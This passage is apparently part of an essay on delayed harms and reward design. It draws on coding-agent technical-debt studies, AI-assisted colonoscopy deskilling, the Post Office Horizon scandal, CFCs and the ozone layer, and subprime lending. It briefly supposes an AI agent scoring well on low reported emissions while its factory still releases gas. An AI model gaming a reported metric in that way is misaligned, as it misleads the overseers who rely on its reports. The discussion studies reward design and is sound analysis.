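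*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. Within the same project, a line written by an agent was 17% less likely than a line written by a human to be changed or deleted at any given time. This estimate gives every pull request equal weight. When every line has equal weight, a few very large pull requests dominate the result, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

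In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices matter. Code from agents that a developer supervises closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions, but in only 3 once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

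They also reran an analysis by Xia and Miller, who had followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines disappeared at about the same rate as human lines, but that bug fixes replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. This contradicts Sawada and colleagues' finding that agents' files need fewer bug fixes. In the rerun, the bug-fix result depended on how the software had sorted changes into fixes and other kinds, so neither finding about bug fixes is secure.

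None of these studies lasted long enough for a debt like the one in the billing example to turn into a loss. That shortcut is still a net saving of 28 hours at six months and 16 hours at one year, when Xia and Miller's study ended. The results can rule out code that fails within weeks, but they can't show whether agents' code is more expensive to own over five years.

### Warnings are not hours

Most of the evidence for technical debt from coding agents comes from programs like SonarQube, which scan code and warn of possible problems. A warning may be a false alarm, or it may flag something that never causes difficulty. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned code before and after each of 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's signature and counted 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to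 maintain without breaking it. In a hand-checked sample, about 86% of the reported problems were real.

The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, so by this measure the agents slightly reduced technical debt. However, they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues found 22.7% of the problems still present in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest alone, although the older and newer problems may differ in other ways. Without a matching figure for human code, these results can't show that agents leave more problems behind than people do.

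A better test of debt is to time people as they work on the code. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) describes a plan for such an experiment. In its second phase, researchers randomly assigned developers to extend programs from the first phase without using AI. Other people had written some of those programs with AI help. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the results, which gave no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was quicker or slower to extend. This experiment came closest to directly measuring the extra time that debt adds to later work. But it tested early assistants that helped a programmer, not agents that work alone, and it covered only one round of extension.

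*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison of agents and people, which was registered in September 2026 and has no results yet. Agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021, chosen from a pool of about 628,000 reported issues in 450 established projects. An agent will see each project as it stood before the human fix, and the researchers will then compare the two fixes on measures of maintainability.

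The design would cover many releases of each project, spanning far more than six months. But it has two weaknesses as a test of debt. First, the measures come from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Second, to estimate how debt builds up, the researchers will add the difference between each pair of fixes to the project's real history, so the agent never works on code it wrote earlier. Coppola and colleagues call this a first-order approximation.

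### Will better models repay the debt?

Most of the code in studies of projects that adopted coding agents dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Later models may write cleaner code, and they may also repair the old code so easily that the debt hardly matters.

Suppose that in month 12 a new model merges the two copies of the billing code, and that checking its work takes somebody 5 hours. The shop has paid 24 hours of interest and 5 for the repair, so it finishes 11 hours ahead, and the first-day score was right to favour the shortcut. In general, a repair that costs r hours has to happen before month

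(40 − r) / 2

for the shortcut to pay off. With r at 5, the deadline is the middle of month 18. Cheap repair therefore helps only if someone notices the debt and orders the repair in time.

The best evidence on whether agents clean up unprompted comes from an experiment in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). It used 100 sequences of three successive changes, drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier changes. The task and the tests stayed the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the code the agent inherited. The experiment produced 1,996 pairs of attempts across five coding systems and two recent models.

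Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they worked on their own earlier code than when they worked on the developers' code. When Pan and colleagues also required all the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. In 68% of cases, the inherited code was already failing earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing.

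One agent, for instance, had to make a program accept text directly. It split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which was a bug. The next task needed similar code, so the agent found its faulty version and reused it.

These agents never saw the failing tests, and nobody asked them to repair anything. The experiment therefore shows that agents seldom fix technical debt by accident, but it doesn't measure how well they fix it when asked.

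When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% of the time on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. Complexity that slows a person down may matter less to an agent. If agents take over maintenance, some of the debt that SonarQube measures could stop causing problems, though people were still doing most of the maintenance in the projects that Sawada and colleagues followed. The projects in the experiment were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, and debt may cause more problems in a large program.

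Failing tests are the easy part to train against. A developer can keep the tests from earlier tasks and include them in the reward, much as *SWE-Master* already does with tests that guard existing features. The earlier tests would catch the line-ending bug on the first day.

In one of the 50 projects, a library for reading schedules, the agent introduced a fault that the tests did not catch until two tasks later. The first task was to make the library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the code used. The original developer defined the missing names once, for the whole file. The agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed all the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, newer code in the file relied on the shared definition, and 8 of the 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

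The experiment's design probably exaggerates this case, because the developers who wrote the newer code could see the shared definition. Anyone working on the agent's version would have noticed that the definition was missing. Still, technical debt does behave this way, in that two versions pass the same tests and only a later change shows which was the shortcut. Across all the systems, the disadvantage of building on an agent's own code grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, which was the last in each sequence.

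## Loss of skill and checking in institutions: colonoscopy and the Post Office

Technical debt stays in the code, where a later programmer can find it. An AI tool can also do delayed harm outside its own work, if its users get out of practice or stop checking its results. A study of Polish doctors suggests the loss of skill could begin within three months. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI, was wrongly trusted for about twenty years.

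### Polish doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. A common measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection tools analyse the camera's picture and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

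Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how the rate changed at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. Using records from September 2021 to March 2022, the researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

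The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Before they began using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

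On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. Somebody who scored the tool at the time, by comparing days with and without it, would have calculated

25.3 − 22.4 = +2.9 points

and called it an improvement. Compared with the doctors' own rate before they had the tool, the result is

25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points

although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors really had got worse at working alone, the tool looked useful partly because of the harm it had done, and a reward based on the same-day comparison would rise as they got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this also inflated the results of earlier randomised trials, which put the benefit of AI at about 8 points on average.

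A patient with a missed adenoma goes home with a clear result, and any cancer may take years to develop. The adenoma detection rate is only an early proxy for whether patients develop cancer. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### Was the AI to blame?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The centres' workload, for example, rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. This was mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in the Science Media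 Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A change of habit would harm patients just as much, but it should be easier to reverse.

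The patients changed too. More were men, which would normally raise the detection rate, and they were slightly younger, which would lower it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the adjustment could have missed a change in the kind of patient examined.

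Some of the detailed results also fit poorly with a general loss of skill. The centre with the highest rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as tends to happen after an unusually good few months even if nothing has changed. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. Doctors also found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination in both periods. If the doctors did miss more growths, they may have missed mostly small ones.

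In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating". A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found it only in this study.

### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

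| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (same measure) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which is less than the 31% fall in Poland.

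This is good evidence against a lasting loss, but it doesn't fully refute the Polish result. By the third phase the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies) suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. Their measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to detecting those.

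A Japanese hospital came closer to the Polish arrangement. It put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched patients and found that the unaided detection rate did not decline over the three years, and that the doctors who had been best at the start improved. That counts against the idea that alternating with AI reduces skill, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

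Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying detail in the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in patients examined without AI and only 16 in those examined with it. Henry and East suspect that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in his *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that these cancers, which averaged about 20 millimetres across, were too large for the tool to make much difference. He thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed.

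One study found a loss of skill but had a serious confounding factor, and two others with different weaknesses found no loss. Experienced doctors probably don't have a large, lasting loss of skill after a few years of using AI-assisted detection. A smaller or temporary loss on days when they work without it is still possible.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees who learn with AI will wait for its markings and never develop a systematic search of their own. The Norwegian trial can't show whether this happens, because even its less experienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

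### Why an AI-free day was necessary

The Polish researchers could measure unaided skill only because the trial kept switching the AI off. If the centres had used it every day, they would have had no unaided rate after December 2021, and nobody would have learned of any loss until the system crashed or a hospital cancelled its contract. Three months would fit inside Carlsmith's six-month training run, but the episode would include no sign of the loss if the AI stayed on throughout, because the score would measure the doctor and the tool together.

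Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. They don't regard the shift of effort as harmful in itself. A doctor who no longer has to look for every small polyp may spend more time on parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The shift becomes unsafe, they argue, when an institution loses the skills it needs when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

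### Horizon, 1999 to 2026

Horizon was software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office to keep the accounts of local branches. The branch managers, called subpostmasters, could be held responsible for missing money.

Suppose a branch has £10,000 in its till and Horizon shows that it should have £12,000. Either £2,000 has gone missing or the software's figure is £2,000 too high. The subpostmaster needs a separate record of the day's transactions to find out which. If the Post Office assumes that Horizon is right, it will treat the difference as evidence of theft.

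Scoring Horizon's work on the day it was done would have missed the problem. An ordinary test of accounting software would check whether it had recorded the sales and produced a balance, and Horizon could do both while its figures were wrong. When a bug created a false shortfall, the score might even have risen, because the software would have appeared to detect a theft.

The damage began almost at once. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the inquiry's findings (summarised in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). About 236 people went to prison, and the Post Office wrongly suspended thousands of others or ended their contracts (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*).

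Public recognition took much longer. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and by September subpostmasters had formed an action group. The new version of Horizon that the Post Office adopted in 2010 also had bugs. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the independent forensic investigators Second Sight and closed its mediation scheme for subpostmasters. These dates come from Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* and from Payne.

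More than 500 subpostmasters then took the Post Office to court. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault. In December 2019, twenty years after the first wrongful prosecution, it agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The High Court ruled that month that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

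According to the timeline of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the government set up the inquiry in September 2020 and gave it legal powers in June 2021, and it began hearing evidence in February 2022. The first volume of its final report appeared in July 2025. In it, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. He wrote that in practice the organisation still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. Williams had not previously said that staff knew of the defects, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, though many witnesses had suggested it since 2022.

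That volume covers the victims and their compensation. The volume that may assign blame had not appeared when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as its earliest date and called even that deeply unlikely. The police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges. Some people with suspect convictions are also still waiting for an answer. The Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's help, separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported complaints that the department's review of those cases was too slow.

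Horizon's harm delay was therefore short, but its recognition delay was ten years counting to the first press report, or twenty counting to the judgment. Before either date, Fujitsu employees knew that the system had bugs, and subpostmasters repeatedly reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office (2025) has since admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

A developer who hopes to correct rewards later should therefore care as much about the source of the correction as about the wait. If a developer had asked the Post Office each year whether its accounting software was reliable, the Post Office would have said yes until at least 2015, and the software would have kept earning full reward. A complaint from a subpostmaster or an early report from an independent investigator could have lowered the reward years before the judgment.

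### How errors drop out of the record

A tool doesn't have to get worse for its errors to become harder to see. Suppose it makes 100 errors a month and people independently check a randomly chosen share c of its work. If the checkers recognise every error they come across, then on average they find

100 × c

errors, and the other 100 × (1 − c) go through. With half the work checked, the office finds 50 errors and misses 50.

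Most of the checks find nothing, so staff come to regard them as a waste of time and turn to other work. Van de Sande and colleagues describe this sensible shift of effort, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that gives it some experimental support. In that study, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

Now suppose the office checks only 5% of the work. It finds 5 errors a month and misses 95. The tool is as unreliable as before, but its record looks ten times better, so even a manager acting in good faith who relies on the record has a reason to cut the checking again.

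At the Post Office, people did notice errors, but their employer or client had decided in advance to blame discrepancies on the subpostmaster. False shortfalls were therefore never recorded as Horizon errors. Each conviction could then make the software look more trustworthy, because a court had accepted its figures.

Finally, the people who could have noticed the problem leave. The Post Office drove many of them out by prosecuting subpostmasters or ending their contracts, and it lost another independent check when it dismissed Second Sight. In a hospital this would happen slowly and without dispute, as doctors who learned to search unaided retire and those who trained with the tool replace them. None of the colonoscopy studies lasted long enough to observe this. If it happens, switching the AI off for a day will still reveal the weakness, but few people may remain who can teach the old skill.

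An office can correct for the reduced checking if it knows how much work it checks and picks the items at random. If it finds 5 errors in 5% of the work, it can estimate that there are about 100 in all, so even a small sample gives a fair estimate over time. But this works only if the checkers are as good as they used to be. If they now catch a fifth fewer errors, roughly the relative drop in the Polish detection rate, they will find 4 instead of 5. The estimate will fall from 100 to 80, and the tool will appear to have improved.

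## Damage to the ozone layer

Around 1930, refrigerator makers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which lies in the stratosphere, well above the weather, and absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Unlike Horizon's false shortfalls, which an honest check could have found in the branch accounts from the start, this damage did not exist yet when the makers adopted CFCs, so no check could have found it. It became obvious about fifty years later and will take most of this century to heal.

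### A refrigerant that passed every test

Suppose that in 1935 a maker of kitchen refrigerators rewarded an AI purchasing agent for buying the cheapest refrigerant that cools well and neither burns nor poisons the household. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which many earlier machines used, fail because a leak can poison people. CFC-12, which became a standard refrigerant, doesn't burn and is barely toxic. The agent buys it and earns full reward.

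That reward would have been correct on everything anyone then measured. More testing for fire and poison would not have helped, and a stricter test would have favoured CFC-12 even more strongly. CFC-12 reacts with almost nothing, which makes it safe in a kitchen but also lets it last long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere.

### From a leak to the stratosphere

The gas first has to escape. A spray can releases it in seconds, but a refrigerator may hold it for decades, until the pipes leak or somebody scraps the machine. Governments are still working out how much old refrigerant they have. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an international fund is helping 127 countries list their stocks of used or unwanted gases and plan how to dispose of them.

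Once in the air, CFCs mix through the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. They circulate there for decades without breaking down, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), while slow air movements carry a little of the gas upwards. In the upper stratosphere, beyond the protection of the ozone layer, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions then follow:

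Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Because the chlorine is a catalyst and isn't used up in this cycle, a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

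Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, and clouds form in this air high in the stratosphere. These clouds amplify the destruction of ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. This creates the ozone hole, a region where the ozone becomes very thin every southern spring.

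### What is left after fifty years

CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, meaning that roughly 1% of what remains breaks down each year. The share of a release still in the air after t years is

exp(−t/100)

At the end of a six-month training run like Carlsmith's, 99.5% of the gas released on the first day would still be in the atmosphere. After 50 years, 61% would remain, and after a century, 37%.

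A CFC molecule releases its ozone-destroying chlorine only when it breaks down, so the 61% of the gas that remains after 50 years has not yet destroyed any ozone. Even a 50-year training episode would therefore miss most of the harm from a purchase made on the episode's first day.

Steady releases also pile up. If a factory lets out one tonne of CFC-12 a year, the amount in the air after t years is

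100 × (1 − exp(−t/100)) tonnes

which comes to 39 tonnes after 50 years. Suppose the owners then halve the leak. The amount keeps rising, because half a tonne a year eventually builds up to 50 tonnes. To hold it steady at 39 they would have to cut the leak by 61%. If they stop it completely, 24 tonnes will still be in the air 50 years later.

The real atmosphere is recovering about as slowly as this suggests. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, on 16 September 1987 and have now phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Levels of the chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term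 recovery trend* (2025).

WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the science every four years. The full report of their newest assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. In November 2026 NASA put the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. On either Antarctic date, recovery would finish about 80 years or more after the treaty and some 140 years after the first CFC refrigerators.

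### One buyer's share of the hole

Even after the damage appeared, it would not have been enough to score the purchasing agent, because the agent's CFCs had mixed with everyone else's. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. They count an area as part of the ozone hole if it has fewer than 220 units. The lowest reading in 1985 was 124, or 96 units below that threshold. If the agent had bought a ten-thousandth of all the CFCs released, and every release did equal damage, its share of the shortfall would be about 0.01 units.

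No instrument could detect the effect of a single purchase of the gas on the ozone layer, because weather changes the readings far more. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with an ozone deficit that peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine levels had hardly changed between the two years, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026. A developer who scored purchases by that year's hole would therefore have rewarded buyers in 2025 and penalized buyers of the same gas in 2026.

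Averaging over many years removes some of this noise but takes longer. In 2018, 31 years after the treaty, scientists reported the first direct satellite evidence of recovery, using measurements from 2005 to 2016. They need a model to estimate the phase-out's effect in any single year. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been at their 2000 peak, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole measured 10.5 million square miles at its largest.

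Even a developer willing to wait indefinitely would have to calculate the agent's penalty from the chemistry, and anyone who knows the chemistry can do that on the day of the purchase.

### The warning of 1974

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, predicted that CFCs would reach the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. They made the prediction from laboratory chemistry and a model of how gases move through the atmosphere, before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer.

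Eleven years later, British Antarctic Survey scientists at the Halley research station reported that the ozone above them was thinning sharply each spring. In satellite records, the lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 units in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 73 by 1994. The harm delay was therefore about fifty years from the first use of CFCs. The recognition delay was about six years, and better instruments could have shortened only that delay.

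The eleven years of warning before the 1985 Halley measurements mattered because CFC-12 stays in the air for so long. About two-fifths of any CFC-12 released between 1974 and 1985 will still be there in 2070, so a buyer who stopped in 1974 prevented damage that a buyer who waited for the measurements could no longer undo.

Molina and Rowland expected a gradual loss of ozone and did not foresee the hole over Antarctica, where polar clouds speed up the loss. A penalty based on their work would have been too small, but still far better than the zero penalty that a score based on observed damage would have given in 1974.

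It is unclear whether anyone would have imposed the penalty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 because of the prediction, but the worldwide treaty came thirteen years after the prediction and only two years after the Halley report. Many people evidently wanted to see the damage first. A developer who scores an agent on forecasts has to be willing to lower a reward while every measurement still looks fine.

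Molina and Rowland's prediction of the damage also came late, some 44 years after refrigerator makers took up CFCs. A careful reviewer in 1935 who considered the long-term effects of CFC-12 would almost certainly have approved it. No method of training would have taught the agent of 1935 to avoid CFCs in order to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew then that CFCs could damage it.

### The replacements

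Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs and later with HFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen, which makes them break down sooner than CFCs, mostly in the lower atmosphere. But they also contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone, so the Montreal Protocol phases them out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and don't damage the ozone layer.

HFCs trap heat, and some trap thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide does, Wang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*. A purchasing agent in the 1990s scored on flammability, toxicity and ozone damage would have bought HFCs and earned full reward, just as its predecessor did with CFCs.

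| Period | Harms counted in the choice | Gases chosen | Harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 1930 | Fire, poisoning | CFCs | Ozone loss |
| From 1987 | The same, plus ozone loss | HCFCs, then HFCs | Warming |
| From 2016 | The same, plus warming | Gases that trap less heat | Possibly lasting pollution from breakdown products |

Ignorance explains only the first omission, because the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, which gave chemists every reason to check their replacements for the same effect. The treaty was about ozone, and countries did not extend it to HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment estimated that carrying out the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption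 of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year.

The move away from CFCs still helped both the ozone layer and the climate. CFCs also trap heat, and the International Ozone Commission credits the Protocol with greatly reducing the warming caused by ozone-depleting substances. A score that leaves out a harm can still lead to a better choice than the old score. A developer who refused to add ozone damage to the score until the list of harms was complete would have kept rewarding CFCs.

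The last row of the table is less certain than the others. Some refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, and two of the treaty's expert panels are to report on how this happens and its environmental effects, according to the Ozone Secretariat's minutes of a July 2026 meeting. Delegates also discuss whether the gases count as PFAS, the persistent pollutants known as "forever chemicals". Nearly a third of the gases under the treaty can count as PFAS, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). That share depends on the definition, and persistence alone doesn't show how much harm a substance does. Campaign groups already treat PFAS pollution from refrigerants as a threat, and their joint statement to the November 2026 meeting lists it beside rising nitrous oxide emissions, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

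Adding a harm to the score also requires measuring it accurately. HFC-23 is one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the treaty, and the amount scientists observe in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. At the same meeting in November, governments asked for more analysis of the gap. If a factory's AI agent were rewarded for low reported emissions, it could score well even if the factory released the gas.

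### How typical is the ozone layer?

CFCs were an unusually favourable case for both forecasting and repair. A fairly small number of companies made them, substitutes were available, and one main mechanism explained the damage. Every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, which is very rare for a treaty. Anyone who took the ozone layer as a model for ecological damage in general would expect far too much of both.

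Having few producers and ready substitutes made it easier to stop the releases, but didn't help anyone predict the damage. Chemists could predict it because it came from a single mechanism. They could test the separate reactions in a laboratory and then calculate what would happen in the atmosphere. The collapse of a fishery has no comparable mechanism and may depend on fishing, temperature, disease and the numbers of several other species. A forecast of it would therefore be much less reliable, and a reward based on that forecast would often penalise the wrong action.

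None of the advantages shortened the physical delay. The gas rises and breaks down at the same speed no matter how few companies make it, and a harm with many causes can take just as long to appear.

Even in this case, some regions still have few stations to monitor these gases, particularly in the Global South. Governments discussed adding stations at their November 2026 meeting and agreed that the gaps matter, but they could not settle the arrangements for the host countries and made no decision.

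## Mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, American lenders made many subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records or little proof of income. Most of these loans looked sound while house prices rose, but huge numbers failed together when prices fell. Because the loss depends on house prices, a risky mortgage may never cost the lender anything, whereas any CFCs that escaped were almost certain to destroy ozone eventually.

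Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house, and two years later can't keep up the payments. If prices have risen by 10%, the family can sell the house for $220,000 and repay the lender in full. If prices have fallen by 15%, the house sells for $170,000 and the lender loses about $20,000. In both cases the lender made the mistake of lending to people who couldn't afford the payments, but it loses money only in the second.

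### A loan that loses money one year in ten

Consider a simpler loan that earns the lender $300 in a normal year and loses $5,000 in a year of falling prices. Prices fall at random in one year out of ten. The average result per year is

0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −230

so the lender should refuse the loan. But if a developer trained an AI agent to approve loans and scored each approval after one year, nine scores in ten would show a profit. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so even a five-year episode would usually reward the agent for a bad loan.

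The table shows how slowly a longer record corrects the mistake.

| Years observed | Chance of no bad year | Chance that the whole record shows a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 18 | 15% | 45% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 11% |

The last column rises at 18 years because 17 good years bring in $5,100, just enough to cover one bad year. A lender with 18 years of records has a 45% chance of seeing a profit on a loan that loses money on average. If prices fell only once in 20 years, the same loan would earn an average of $35 a year and be worth making. A lender can't reliably distinguish one bad year in ten from one in twenty with a few decades of records.

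A short training run can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a safer loan earns $300 in a normal year and loses only $1,000 in a bad one, for an average profit of $170. If the developer trained the agent during a fall in prices, the agent would learn to refuse this loan too.

### Why a million loans can count as one

Developers can often make up for the rarity of an event by running more attempts in parallel, as long as the event occurs independently in each attempt. If every loan had its own one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000, say because the borrower fell ill, a developer could watch 1,000 loans for a single year. The average result would be close to −$230, with a standard error of about $50, so the developer would know that these loans lose money.

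A fall in house prices affects all the loans at once. In a normal year, each of the 1,000 loans earns $300, and so would each of a million. Adding more loans to the normal-year figures therefore would not show the developer that a bad year is possible.

Real loans face both kinds of risk. If the results of any two loans have a correlation of ρ, then n loans reveal as much about the long-run average as

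n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent loans. With ρ at 0.05, a million loans are worth about 20 independent ones, and a billion are still worth about 20. In the example where only falling prices matter, ρ is 1 and a million loans are worth one.

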